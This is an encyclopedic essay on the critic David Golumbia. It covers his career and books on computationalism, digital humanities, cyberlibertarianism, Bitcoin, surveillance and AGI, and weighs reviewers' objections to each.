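# David Golumbia: from financial software to the criticism of digital technology and AI

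## Education, software work and the first book, 1963 to 2010

David Golumbia (1963–2023) was an American professor of English who wrote about the politics of computing. He argued that some beliefs treated as facts about computers, above all the belief that the mind is a computer, serve the interests of states and large companies. He applied this argument to AI research in his first book, published in 2009, and again late in life in essays on artificial general intelligence and ChatGPT.

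### English, linguistics and Wall Street

Golumbia took a BA at Oberlin College, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's *David Golumbia*, and studied English as a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Digital in the Humanities*, he recalled being drawn there to analytic philosophy, a largely English-language tradition based on close logical argument, when few literary critics cared for it. Much of that philosophy was then about computational models, especially models of the brain. As he was finishing graduate school, he joined a financial software firm on Wall Street. He worked in product management and development, read more computer science, and began writing about digital culture during the first internet bubble. His first academic job came in 2003, in English and media studies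 at the University of Virginia. As far as he knew, he was one of the first two people any university hired as a "digital humanist", though he later fell out with that field.

How long Golumbia worked in software is harder to settle. He said "several years". The University of Virginia (2009) gave "more than 10 years" as a software designer, *David Golumbia, In Memoriam* (de Vries and Lovink, 2023) gave a decade, and *Cultural Illogic*, a hostile 2011 review by David Auerbach, gave ten years as a software product manager at Dow Jones, the financial news company. These accounts may not be independent, since *Gaming the System* (Brian Lennon, 2009) quotes almost the same phrase from Harvard University Press's publicity for the book. The dates make a full decade plausible. Platform.coop puts his PhD in 1999, and a job that began only then would have lasted about four years before he went to Virginia.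 Ten years would mean starting around 1993, before he finished his thesis, which agrees with his own account and with Gerard (2023), a friend's obituary that places the financial software work in the 1990s. So he was on Wall Street before the doctorate and stayed until about 2003. Auerbach is the only source for the Dow Jones job.

His background in linguistics matters because the book attacks Noam Chomsky, the most famous linguist of the age. Golumbia's post at Virginia covered English, media studies and linguistics, and his later employer, Virginia Commonwealth University, listed linguistics among his research interests. He wrote on Chomsky for the journal *Language Sciences* and worked on digital archives of endangered languages. *American Scientist* (2010) called him a "linguist and media scholar", which fairly describes what he taught and published. But his doctorate was in English,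 and none of these accounts mentions a degree in linguistics. In a conversation printed in *Alternative Historiographies of the Digital Humanities*, he described himself and his interviewer, Dorothy Kim, as "English professors by training".

### From a theory of mind to the power of companies

Harvard University Press published *The Cultural Logic of Computation* in the spring of 2009. The book criticizes what Golumbia called computationalism, the belief that "something like rational calculation might account for every part of the material world", including minds and societies. He argued that brains, languages and politics are "analog", meaning that they come in degrees, have blurred edges, and are seldom exact even where they can be. He did not deny that computers are useful, or that parts of thought and language can be described in computational terms.

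He also thought the belief had long been tied to a kind of politics. He linked the ideas of Hobbes, Descartes and Leibniz, who saw reasoning as a kind of mechanism, with strong states and conservative rule, and contrasted these thinkers with doubters such as Locke, Hume, Marx and Nietzsche. The division is rough, and Auerbach poked fun at it, but it explains why a book about computers has four parts that run from cognition through language and culture to politics, before an epilogue called *Computers without Computationalism*.

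Golumbia starts with Noam Chomsky, the MIT linguist, because Chomsky made computation respectable in the study of language. In the 1950s Chomsky argued that a finite stock of words and rules can generate infinitely many sentences, and he sorted possible rule systems into four classes, the Chomsky hierarchy. Each class can describe everything that the class below it can, and more. The hierarchy therefore puts human languages on the same scale as the formal languages of logic and programming. Golumbia objects that this makes it natural to think of English as a very complicated programming language and of the speaker as the machine that runs it. Chomsky himself did not conclude that computers could be made to process language, and he called machine translation "pointless as well as probably quite hopeless", but others did, including the military sponsors of such research. Golumbia adds that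 Chomsky located language in the reasoning individual, which suited Cold War universities wary of Marxism, and that his success pushed aside a linguistics that had paid close attention to other cultures. Golumbia therefore argues, in the book's most provocative claim, that Chomsky moved linguistics to the right despite being on the far left himself.

Golumbia then turned from language to thought, and to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor started from functionalism, the doctrine that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, regardless of what it is made of, much as the same program can run on different machines. He added that all thinking takes place in the symbols of an inner code, which he called the "language of thought". Golumbia saw in this idea a very old wish for one universal language beneath the untidy variety of real ones.

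In chapter 4 of *The Cultural Logic of Computation*, he finds the engineers' version of that wish in a 1949 memorandum by the mathematician Warren Weaver. Weaver proposed that a Chinese book is really an English book in "Chinese code", so the methods that had broken German ciphers might also work for translation. Golumbia points out that the wartime machines only recovered German text from cipher, and somebody still had to read the German. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had already warned Weaver that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for the scheme. Weaver answered that a vocabulary of 2,000 words, with every two-word combination also counted as a word, comes to four million entries, which a computer could easily handle. Golumbia replies that a longer table does not help if words like "get" and "do" have no stable counterparts in other languages.

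His main example from AI itself is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd built at MIT in the late 1960s and early 1970s. SHRDLU held typed conversations about colored blocks on a table, using a vocabulary of about 200 words. It is a textbook case of symbolic AI because Winograd wrote the grammatical categories and the logical and spatial relations into the program by hand, and the program applied explicit rules to them. A neural network adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs fit a body of examples, rather than following rules that someone wrote. What it has learned is spread across those weights, so nobody can read it directly.

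Golumbia dwells on a moment when the user tells SHRDLU that a "steeple" is a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid. SHRDLU then builds one on request. The program has a definition of the word but no concept of a church, and it could not follow someone who used "steeple" as a metaphor. Winograd, SHRDLU's creator, came to agree with such critics, abandoned the project, and began to treat language as a practice that makes sense only inside a shared world.

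Golumbia's criticism of SHRDLU has held up better than the forecast he drew from it and similar cases. He saw good reasons to doubt that computers would ever speak human language, and he thought that narrow successes, such as automatic summaries of baseball games, looked like "the absolute limit of computational language production". That forecast failed, as language models now write and translate freely on almost any subject. They learned to do this from huge bodies of text, however, and in the book Golumbia is noticeably less critical of statistical methods than of hand-written rules.

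The second half of the book turns from the mind to the market. A company must sort people before it can compute with them, and Golumbia calls this sorting "striation", a term the French philosophers Deleuze and Guattari used for ruling lines across a smooth surface. His example is PRIZM, a product of the marketing company Claritas, which divided American consumers into 14 groups and 66 segments, largely by postal code. "Young Digerati" were affluent and lived near fitness clubs and microbrew bars. "Big City Blues" was half Latino, with low incomes, and more than 40% of its residents had no high school diploma. Anti-discrimination law can be used against a bank that charges black borrowers more, but it is much harder to apply to a segment that mixes ethnicity with rent, age and shopping habits, and the residents mostly do not know that the segment exists.

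When Golumbia says that computers concentrate power, he means that ordinary users gain something but the owners of big databases gain far more, including knowledge about a population that the population itself does not have. PopMatters' *The Cultural Logic of Computation*, a favorable and plainly written review of his book, explains the psychological half of the argument. Computer users feel mastery over data and even over other people, so they are unlikely to notice how much of that mastery belongs to whoever runs the network.

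### Reading Age of Empires

Golumbia's most detailed illustration is Microsoft's strategy game *Age of Empires II*, with its expansion. The player picks one of 18 civilizations, gathers food, wood, stone and gold, raises an army and attacks neighboring civilizations. Each civilization has fixed advantages. British shepherds work 25% faster than others, Korean stone miners work 20% faster, the Aztecs produce soldiers 15% faster, and Mayan resources last 20% longer. All the civilizations advance through the same ages, from the Dark Age to the Imperial Age, with slight differences in how their buildings look.

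Golumbia focuses on what a player cannot do. The Chinese side includes no Tibetans or Uyghurs. Peoples cannot mix or form over time; Koreans are Koreans from the first minute, and their character consists of a few bonuses. History moves only toward better technology, and culture is largely decorative. There is also no point in building a contented kingdom, because a game in which nobody wants more soon becomes dull. He then compares the game to PRIZM and to the planning software that companies use to track stock and labor. All three represent people as labels with quantities attached, and a manager's job is to maximize those quantities.

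Auerbach replied that one could say the same of Monopoly, Diplomacy or chess. Chess is a poor comparison because its pieces don't represent real peoples such as the Aztecs. Diplomacy is a better one because it is a board game, played without a computer, in which named European powers have interchangeable armies. Crude history therefore seems common in war games generally, and the computer adds more quantities and hides the bookkeeping. Golumbia's argument depends on those additions changing how people think about real societies. They may well do so, but finding out would require studying the players as well as the game's rules.

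### Charges and replies

Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. Lennon, a literary scholar, admired it as a real challenge to the claim that digital technology had broken with everything before it. Marilyn Lombardi, in American Scientist, found the early chapters dry but Golumbia's misgivings important. Auerbach called the book an embarrassment. A reader commented below his review that Auerbach had never said what the book's core argument was. That is true, but his specific criticisms are worth considering one at a time.

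Golumbia begins with guilt by association. He recalls that Nazi Germany used IBM's equipment in its extermination program, and calls it "provocative" that a genocide coincided with a growth in computing power. He grants in the same sentence that genocide needs no computers, so his argument rests on the association alone. Lombardi, in American Scientist, also objected to the slide from concentrated computing power to concentration camps "on the strength of a single word". One could defend the passage by saying that efficient records help a murderous state find its victims. That is a serious argument, but Golumbia only hints at it.

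The charge about Chomsky is roughly half right. Auerbach quotes Golumbia's remark that Chomsky's institutional politics "are often described exactly as authoritarian", but omits the first half of the sentence, which says that most people understand his real-world politics as radically left. Golumbia had addressed the point a year earlier. Lennon admired the book but thought its portrait of Chomsky as a religious authority with acolytes was its one failing, and also complained that it placed Chomsky on the right. In *Playing with Rules*, his reply of April 2010, Golumbia apologized if the book gave that impression. He called Chomsky's political writings authentically leftist, and conceded that "institutional" was probably the wrong word, since he had meant only Chomsky's position as a linguist. He still maintained that Chomsky's strict separation of science from politics is itself a piece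 of right-wing academic discourse.

That is a reasonable retreat. He then weakened it somewhat by guessing that Chomsky's linguistics would have admirers in conservative think tanks, a guess he labeled speculative. Nothing in the reply justifies the book's remark that Chomsky's devoted followers are nearly all straight white men whom outsiders might take for "computer geeks". Even if that were so, it would not affect whether the theory is true.

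Some of the problems in Golumbia's argument come from words with two meanings. He thought it revealing that Chomsky, an anarchist, had built something called a hierarchy. William Benzon, who had studied with the computational linguist David Hays, disputed this in *Golumbia Fails to Understand Chomsky, Computation, and Computational Linguistics* (2016), on the blog New Savanna. One class of grammars ranks above another because it can do more, not because it has authority over it. Benzon, who admits that he had not read the whole book, also rejected Golumbia's statement that computational linguistics is "almost indistinguishable" from Chomsky's program. The field began before Chomsky published, and Hays developed his ideas in opposition to him. Its practitioners also had to make programs run in limited time and memory, while Chomsky studied abstract machines. Golumbia's own fifth chapter supports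 Benzon on this point, since it shows the professional computational linguists as skeptics and the true believers as mostly outsiders.

Golumbia also criticized object-oriented programming, in which programmers divide a program into "objects" that each combine data with the operations that act on it. He suggested that programmers favor this approach because it mirrors their faith in an "objective" world of well-defined things, and noted that some object-oriented languages, including Java, have run slower than their rivals. Auerbach said he could not tell what the objection was. The difference in speed does show that raw efficiency cannot explain why programmers favor the approach. But the passage leaves out a more practical explanation than ideology, which is that objects make it easier for large teams to divide up a big program and repair it later.

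The XML charge is much weaker. XML is a format in which tags name the parts of a document, and Auerbach mocks Golumbia for attacking it as a "top-down" standard and then recommending Microsoft Word, as though a file format and a word processor were alternatives. Golumbia shows in chapter 5 that he knows the difference, since he says that future versions of Word will store their files in XML. He disagreed with scholars who believed that every text is fundamentally a single hierarchy of nested parts, which tags can capture. Verse drama is the standard counterexample, which the theory's defenders had themselves acknowledged. A sentence may run past the end of a line, and two characters may share a line, so sentences, lines and speeches overlap instead of nesting. Golumbia was happy for companies to exchange data in XML, but he did not want literary scholars to spend their days tagging meanings.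 He preferred Word because it marks headings and fonts and otherwise does not interfere with the writing.

Still, the chapter contains errors. Golumbia wrongly says that Word files contain PostScript, a language for describing pages to printers, throughout their text. By 2009, Word had been saving in XML by default for two years. Chapter 4 makes a similar mistake when it says that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded Chomsky's work in the 1950s, since the agency was not founded until 1958. None of these errors undoes an argument, but they matter more because the book relies on his authority as a programmer.

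Auerbach's most damaging criticism concerns neural networks. Golumbia implies that connectionism, the approach to AI that uses them, is politically less suspect than symbolic AI. Yet companies routinely use neural networks and other non-symbolic methods for data mining, which worries him in the chapters on business. Auerbach concludes that Golumbia has confused the uses of computers with their structure. A defender can answer that the book criticizes both a theory of the mind and a way of running institutions, and that the first criticism does not apply to neural networks because they do not assume that thought follows explicit rules. But this defense weakens the link between the two halves of the book, since Claritas could sort the country into 66 segments without relying on Chomsky's or Fodor's theories.

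Finance, which Golumbia knew first-hand, offers a better link than linguistics. In *Playing with Rules* he cites Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that borrowed enormous sums because its computer models rated its positions as safe. The models depended on the fund's long and short positions continuing to move closely together, but in the crisis the correlation fell to 80% and the fund collapsed. In August 2007 many hedge funds with sophisticated models turned out to have made similar bets, so they were adding to one another's risks when they thought they were offsetting them. In both cases, misplaced trust in calculation did direct harm through powerful institutions, regardless of the kind of program used.

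To build on such cases, Golumbia would have had to rely on his broad definition of computationalism as faith in calculation generally. That definition covers neural networks as easily as SHRDLU, but under it Chomsky and Fodor, with whom the book begins, no longer have a special role.

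## Virginia Commonwealth University, digital humanities and Bitcoin, 2010 to 2018

In 2010 Golumbia moved to the English department of Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), in Richmond, where he worked for the rest of his life. According to the VCU Department of English's *Community mourns the passing of colleague and friend, David Golumbia* (2023), he was a founding teacher of the doctoral program Media, Art, and Text and a vocal defender of the faculty's right to govern itself. He called his courses "digital studies", meaning the study of digital technology as part of culture, using the methods English professors already applied to film and television.

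He also kept a blog, *uncomputing*, and the editors of the literary journal *boundary 2* asked him to start a section on digital culture. Arne De Boever, in *In Memoriam*, calls him a founding and driving force behind the journal's online arm, b2o, for which he solicited reviews and edited special issues. In *The Digital Turn*, his opening note for the section, Golumbia took the journal's late arrival at the subject as a sign of healthy caution and remarked how rarely digital humanists and other literary scholars cited one another. That same month he and a VCU colleague, Jennifer Rhee, had held a symposium on digital humanities that focused mainly on race, class and gender. To their knowledge, it was the first event devoted to the field that resembled an ordinary humanities conference.

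### The quarrel with digital humanities

Digital humanities is the academic field that uses computing tools and methods in humanities research. The dean who oversaw Golumbia's hiring at the University of Virginia had told him not to worry about what the term meant, because whatever he did would count. He kept writing cultural criticism and found over the years that it did not count. In his 2016 interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he said that the field had grown out of hostility to political and cultural studies and gave its members a refuge from arguments about race, class and gender. One of its best-known techniques, "distant reading", searches databases of texts for patterns. Golumbia thought it pushed aside the close reading of particular books and their history.

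Golumbia was also troubled by the size of digital humanities grants. A grant in English had usually meant a year's salary to write a book. Now the Mellon Foundation and the federal National Endowment for the Humanities were paying for digital projects, and some English scholars could win $300,000 to $400,000. He said administrators concluded that English could have funding if it did digital work. He conceded that this money had not been taken from his colleagues, since the endowment's individual fellowships continued as before. He was therefore alleging harm to a department's priorities, which is harder to measure than a budget cut.

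Golumbia had a sharper argument against the view, held by some digital humanists, that members of the field ought to know how to code. Creating a blog counted as digital humanities in the late 1990s, when it took a little code, but no longer counted once better software made it easy. A field that consists of whatever still requires code has no settled subject. Golumbia pointed out that computational linguists care about methods and results and do not ask who wrote the script. Digital humanists also did not apply the rule consistently, since Franco Moretti and Alan Liu, two prominent figures in the field, openly said that they could not program. Golumbia, a former professional programmer whom the field did not regard as a member, concluded that the rule let insiders exclude people as needed. The inconsistency shows that coding was not the real test, but it does not show that the real test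 was political.

He went further in the same interview, saying that science and engineering education has "a kind of white supremacy" built into it, a claim he introduced as extreme. He also said that women met more hostility in digital humanities than in the rest of English, but he gave no figures.

Golumbia published "Neoliberal Tools (and Archives)" with Daniel Allington and Sarah Brouillette in the Los Angeles Review of Books on May 1, 2016. By neoliberalism he meant the spread of markets into parts of life that had been outside them, including universities. The three authors traced digital humanities to a tradition of textual scholarship centered on the University of Virginia. They argued that its success had mostly displaced politically progressive scholarship, and they called on colleagues to resist it.

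Three literary scholars who used computational methods themselves answered within days in *Beyond Resistance* (Piper, Spahr and So, 2016). They agreed that the field favored "deliverables" and had close ties to companies such as Google, and they shared the worry that it produced less progressive work, on the whole, than the rest of the humanities. But they thought the history gave one university and a few men far too much credit, and left out scholars such as Lauren Klein, who had used data visualization to study American slavery. They also argued that no method has a politics until somebody uses it. Close reading, which Golumbia prized, owed much to the New Criticism, a mid-century school that emphasized the text alone, and many scholars have traced that emphasis to segregationist roots. Their own counts had exposed elitism and gender disparities in academic publishing.

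Greenspan (2019), in *The Scandal of Digital Humanities*, added that many of the field's projects are broken or unfinished, and that any manager would consider a program that spends days searching old texts for patterns a poor investment. In his view, digital humanists attract blame because they make visible the labor and equipment that all scholarship now needs. He conceded that the field might worsen existing market pressures.

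Piper and his colleagues have the stronger argument about method, because a count of who gets published can make a university look bad as easily as good. Neither side had the evidence to settle the claim about displacement, which implies that political criticism lost jobs, students or journal space to digital work. One could count all of these, as Piper and his colleagues suggested, but unfortunately the debate produced little such counting.

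### Cyberlibertarianism and the left

Golumbia connected the digital humanists' claim to special authority with a much wider outlook that he called cyberlibertarianism, a term he took from critics of the 1990s such as the philosopher of technology Langdon Winner. He eventually defined it as the view that elected governments have no power over digital technology, or ought to have none. Paris Marx (2023) quotes this definition from a 2022 reading in *Remembering David Golumbia*. Golumbia worried more about people who held this view without being libertarians in general than about declared libertarians.

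Golumbia first put the case to a wide readership in December 2013, with *Cyberlibertarians' Digital Deletion of the Left* in the American socialist magazine Jacobin. He asked why, if computers spread democracy and equality, the left had grown so weak as computers spread. Part of his answer concerned vocabulary. "Free", "open" and "innovation" name things that people on the left already want. In technology policy, however, "free" often means free of regulation, and once one side of a dispute has the label "open", the other looks closed and few people examine what either side proposes. Another part drew on the historian of economics Philip Mirowski, who compared the free-market movement to Russian dolls. In Mirowski's comparison, people in the outer dolls help those at the center without knowing it, and often must not know it.

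One of Golumbia's examples was the campaign against SOPA and PIPA, two American anti-piracy bills. Activists believed they were defending the internet from corporations, but Google supported the campaign, and the result favored companies of its kind over film studios and record labels. Another was Code for America, a nonprofit that recruits programmers to improve government services. It also encouraged startups to profit from public data, as the property site Zillow does with records that taxpayers paid for. Golumbia also criticized the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. He counted six of its eleven directors as overt libertarians, entrepreneurs or executives, and repeated another group's charge that Google paid EFF to lobby or consult. EFF rejected that description.

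The point about vocabulary is the most useful part of the essay, because readers can test it on any policy document with "open" in its title. The examples are less convincing. A person could oppose SOPA for fear that copyright holders would get whole websites blocked, and that fear isn't mistaken just because Google gained too. Golumbia also listed encryption among the tools "whose chief benefit is their ability to escape regulation". He wrote that six months after Edward Snowden had revealed the scale of American government surveillance, when many people on the left valued encryption as protection from it.

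*Lefties Contemplate the Pain of "Cyberlibertarianism"*, a reply in Reason, the main libertarian magazine in the United States, accepts more of Golumbia's case than its mockery suggests. The writer agrees that digital technology favors libertarian ends and welcomes the results, including 3D-printed guns, gambling at home and a currency outside government control. The writer also argues that the left cannot consistently want decentralization, since its program requires a central authority to manage income and consumption. This is a caricature of people who want both strong public services and local control. But the reply also raises a real objection to Golumbia's claim that cyberlibertarians see society's problems as engineering problems. Libertarians typically believe in spontaneous order, the idea that good arrangements emerge without anyone designing them, which is nearly the opposite of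 engineering society to a plan.

Golumbia's early definitions of cyberlibertarianism were open to this objection. In 2013 he summarized it as "computerization will set us free". In *Ciberlibertarismo*, an essay in Spanish, he used almost the same slogan and called it deliberately vague (Golumbia, 2015). His later definition, about oversight, avoids the problem because planners and believers in spontaneous order can both want the government to stay away.

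### The Politics of Bitcoin

Bitcoin gave Golumbia an example of a system whose rules anyone could read in its software. It is a digital currency that has run since 2009 without a central bank. Many computers keep copies of a single public ledger, the blockchain. "Miners" compete to add each new block of transactions by using brute computation to solve a puzzle, and the winner receives newly created coins.

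Golumbia was writing about Bitcoin on his blog by January 2014. In *Bitcoinsanity 1*, Golumbia (2014) observed that economists and financial journalists who doubted Bitcoin's importance received shocking abuse. He knew the financial side from his years on Wall Street. The University of Minnesota Press published his short book *The Politics of Bitcoin: Software as Right-Wing Extremism* in September 2016.

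The book's main exhibit is the limit on supply. The reward for a block began at 50 coins and halves every 210,000 blocks, which takes about four years at ten minutes a block. The first period therefore produced 10.5 million coins, the second 5.25 million, the third 2.625 million, and so on. The total is

210,000 × 50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 210,000 × 50 × 2 = 21 million.

Rounding makes the true figure very slightly smaller. Three quarters of the coins there will ever be already existed when the book appeared.

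Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, presented the limit as a protection against inflation. Golumbia traced that reasoning to the John Birch Society, a far-right American group, and its founder Robert Welch. Economists today usually use "inflation" to mean a general rise in prices, but Welch used it to mean an increase in the amount of currency, which he regarded as a hidden tax that benefits whoever prints the money. On this view the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, robs the public whenever it creates dollars, and some versions name Jewish bankers as the beneficiaries. In VCU News' *VCU professor discusses 'The Politics of Bitcoin'* (2016), Golumbia said he feared that newcomers drawn by talk of "revolution" would pick up this account of the Fed along with the software, and be readier to believe it when they heard it from the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones. Some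 of his friends on the left insisted that Bitcoin would help bring about socialism but had trouble explaining how.

A country that adopted Bitcoin as its only money would be making a conservative political choice, much like the choice of a gold standard, because the supply of coins is fixed. A standard identity in economics is MV = PQ, where M is the number of coins, V the number of times each changes hands in a year, Q the quantity of goods sold for coins and P their average price. Fixing M does not fix P. If trade in bitcoin doubles while V stays the same, prices halve, and a borrower who owes ten coins must sell twice as many goods to repay them. Lenders and holders of coins gain. No authority can create more coins to help debtors or to stop a banking panic.

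But a worker who buys some coins to send money home and sells them the same day has not made that choice. Golumbia himself owned bitcoin and ether, a rival currency, while he was writing the book, and later sold them at a tidy profit, according to Breaker's *Why Crypto's Most Hated Skeptic Thinks the Crash Was a "Very Welcome Development"* (2018). He did not think that every use of the technology was right-wing, and Berfrois (2017) quotes a caveat from the book to that effect. The history is also less damning than he made it, since writers applied the word "inflation" to the currency itself long before Welch founded the John Birch Society in 1958. The book's subtitle conflates the hard-money rule in Bitcoin's code with the conspiracy theory about the Fed, which comes from some of Bitcoin's promoters.

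Michael Munger, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, thought Golumbia's first book was well done but called this one a "dumpster fire". He accused Golumbia of arguing through guilt by association, as if vegetarianism must be wicked because Hitler practiced it. He also objected that Golumbia lumped together thinkers who disagreed. Ayn Rand and Murray Rothbard hated each other, and Milton Friedman, whom Golumbia places in the same camp, came to accept the need for a centrally managed currency. Golumbia often quoted these thinkers' critics instead of the thinkers themselves. He also wrote that few attitudes typify Bitcoin's promoters better than those of "Sanjuro", who had set up a market for the assassination of politicians. Munger is right about all of this, and Golumbia's use of Sanjuro as a typical example is indefensible.

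Golumbia and Munger also disagreed about inflation. Golumbia took Bitcoin's violent price swings as proof that a capped supply does not prevent inflation. Munger replied that the swings reflect speculation and don't disprove the claim about supply. Each is right by his own definition, since Golumbia means rising prices and Munger means a growing money supply. If a coin falls from $1,000 to $500, everything priced in dollars costs twice as many coins, although nobody has created any extra. The cap can therefore reassure someone who fears that a government will print money, but not someone who wants stable prices.

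Munger's closing argument helps his side less. He says Bitcoin matters most in countries such as Somalia, where people cannot rely on banks or courts, and that there it "makes government unnecessary". Golumbia had said that Bitcoin and the blockchain, as currently configured, "satisfy needs that make sense only in the context of right-wing politics". A Somali trader's need for a working payment system is a clear counterexample to that claim, but the hope of making government unnecessary is very close to the politics Golumbia said he had found.

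The scholarly reception was warmer. Quinn DuPont (2017), reviewing *The Politics of Bitcoin* for the *Journal of Cultural Economy*, called it a "carefully researched yet exciting polemic". DuPont had read a draft and warned Golumbia that it was borderline one-sided, but was glad that Golumbia ignored the warning. His main criticism was of the ending, where he wondered whether Golumbia had given the conspiracy theories too much weight. By 2017 IBM, Microsoft and the shipping company Maersk were investing in blockchains, which would be odd if the technology were a tool of the anti-government fringe. Golumbia later answered in the Breaker interview that IBM's system is an ordinary distributed database in which one central body controls the participating computers, so its success is weak evidence about Bitcoin.

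Golumbia had a better argument, which does not depend on the John Birch Society. Bitcoin mining rewards whoever can buy the most equipment and electricity, and DuPont reports that industrial operations in China already did most of it. Power had therefore moved from central banks, which answer at least partly to governments, to firms that answer to nobody, rather than spreading out as Bitcoin's promoters say it does. Golumbia told Breaker that calling a system decentralized does not distribute its resources evenly.

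Golumbia continued this criticism in magazines, with "Zealots of the Blockchain" in *The Baffler* and an essay for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, which argued that cryptocurrencies are neither currencies nor stocks. He also tried to remove a legal obstacle to regulation by arguing, in Just Money's *Virtual Currencies and the State*, that running software is not speech, so a government that shut down a blockchain would not be censoring anyone.

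### Surveillance, with Chris Gilliard

Around this time Golumbia began to write with Chris Gilliard, a Michigan college teacher who studied privacy. The subject suited Golumbia because he had accused cyberlibertarians of watching the state closely while letting companies do as they liked. Late in 2017 Gilliard had asked on Twitter for examples of the technology industry's abuses and received about 500 replies. In *There Are No Guardrails on Our Privacy Dystopia* (2018), Golumbia and Gilliard describe a quiz on the subject that Gilliard gave to a university audience. It included a true story that Uber had worked out which passengers were having one-night stands, and an invented one that a genealogy company had bought graveyards to extract DNA from the corpses. Nobody in the room dismissed any of the stories as impossible.

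They concluded from this that only technical feasibility and profit now limited what companies did. Their own essay includes exceptions, such as Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera that met strong public resistance, though they note that such victories often don't last. They called for "serious government regulation", pointed to the European Union's new data protection law as a possible model, and wanted people without technical training to have a say before companies build a product. Golumbia made fewer constructive proposals in most of his writing on Bitcoin.

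*Luxury Surveillance*, a later essay by Gilliard and Golumbia, compares the Apple Watch with a court-ordered ankle monitor. Both track the body and send the data elsewhere, and the watch may gather more health data than a parole officer could without a warrant. The essay defines luxury surveillance as surveillance that people pay for and regard as a benefit. Gilliard had already used the phrase in Urban Omnibus' *Caught in the Spotlight*. The essay describes fitness-tracker wearers as "putting themselves on parole", which goes too far, since they can take the device off without being sent to prison. The comparison works better as a point about class, because buyers who experience tracking as care have little reason to ask what the same technology does to people who cannot refuse it.

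## Essays on artificial general intelligence and ChatGPT, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 Golumbia returned to AI, a main subject of his first book, with the essay "The Great White Robot God: Artificial General Intelligence and White Supremacy". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. He wrote a second essay, "ChatGPT Should Not Exist", in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI barely appears in his last book, so these two essays are the main sources for his later views on it.

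### The Great White Robot God

Golumbia discussed the first essay on the podcast Parallax Views. He traced his interest to the New Atheists, a group of writers hostile to religion, and above all to Sam Harris. He thought Harris and Richard Dawkins had become entangled in anti-Muslim rhetoric and in the debate over whether genes explain part of the gap in average IQ scores between racial groups. He argued that belief in AGI is connected to that debate. He also thought the technology industry resembled the alt-right, a loose online movement of white nationalists and their allies, because people in both revered rationality and looked down on emotion.

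Golumbia harshly criticized two believers in powerful AI, Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kurzweil, an inventor and author, predicts a "Singularity", when machines improve themselves so fast that they leave human intelligence far behind. Golumbia called such ideas crankery. Lee Konstantinou recounts in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, skipped high school and college to try to create superhuman AI. Yudkowsky later became the best-known person warning that it would kill everyone. Golumbia held that his thinking fits with that of the alt-right, which Yudkowsky firmly rejects.

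Harris is the obvious link between the two subjects. In 2017 he sympathetically interviewed Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and he has also warned the public about superintelligent machines. Current Affairs' *the singularity prophets* (2020) adds that Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, who write about the dangers of AI, had between them appeared on the podcasts of Harris and Joe Rogan. But the same sentence also lists talks at the United Nations and books that Barack Obama recommended. Authors who want to spread a warning go wherever there is an audience, so their appearances are poor evidence of their politics.

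Golumbia's case combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. He argued that belief in AGI shares a history with belief in racial differences in intelligence, and that the people who hold these beliefs share political views. He also called the popular idea of AI philosophically incoherent, which would be a serious objection whatever the politics of AI researchers.

The historical claim is the most promising, because both sides use the phrase "general intelligence". In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, which he attributed to a single general ability. Writers who ranked races by IQ later relied on that idea. To show that AI researchers inherited it, a historian would have to find evidence of the borrowing in their citations, letters or funding.

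Even proof that AGI took the phrase "general intelligence" from IQ research might not matter much, because the phrase has changed its meaning. Spearman's general ability is a claim about how people differ, while AGI refers to the range of things one machine can do. A machine with a thousand separate parts, each good at one task, could qualify as AGI without having anything like Spearman's single ability. Talk of "superintelligence" comes closer to IQ because it ranks all minds on one scale, with insects near the bottom and future machines above people. But someone can believe in that scale and also believe that all races are equally intelligent.

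Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, whose work is summarized in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argued that white audiences associate intelligence, professional work and power with white people, and therefore picture an intelligent machine as white. Researchers can test that claim against film posters and stock photographs. But it is about how people imagine AI, and a researcher could accept all of it and still want to build AGI.

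Yudkowsky's own rejection of the alt-right counts against the political claim. Golumbia could have replied, as he argued in his work on cyberlibertarianism, that people often advance a politics they do not hold. But that reply makes everyone's stated views irrelevant, so the claim would need evidence about effects. A study could, for instance, follow new readers of Yudkowsky's writings for several years and see whether they moved to the right more often than other programmers of the same age. A shared reverence for reason is much weaker evidence, since it can also lead to liberal conclusions. Jeremy Bentham wanted to settle moral questions by adding up pleasures and pains, and used this method to argue against punishing homosexuality.

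An incoherent idea is different from an impossible one. A perpetual motion machine is impossible, but anyone can understand what it would do, whereas a place north of the North Pole makes no sense. Golumbia may well have been right that the AI of films like *The Terminator* is incoherent, because it conflates being good at tasks with having a will of one's own. But the definition of AGI in terms of human tasks is only vague, not contradictory, since people can do those tasks.

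Venkatesh Rao, a technology writer, makes a related objection in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* without mentioning race. Rao thinks AGI is not "a well-posed concept" and adds that people are not AGIs either. For Rao, expecting today's systems to develop into one is like expecting better and better airplanes to turn into a time machine. Anyone who makes this objection should say what it predicts. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas, complained of skeptics who promise to reconsider when AI does some dramatic thing, then choose a new test once it has. His complaint doesn't apply to critics who call AGI incoherent, because they never set a test, but for the same reason their view gives no guidance about what machines will be able to do.

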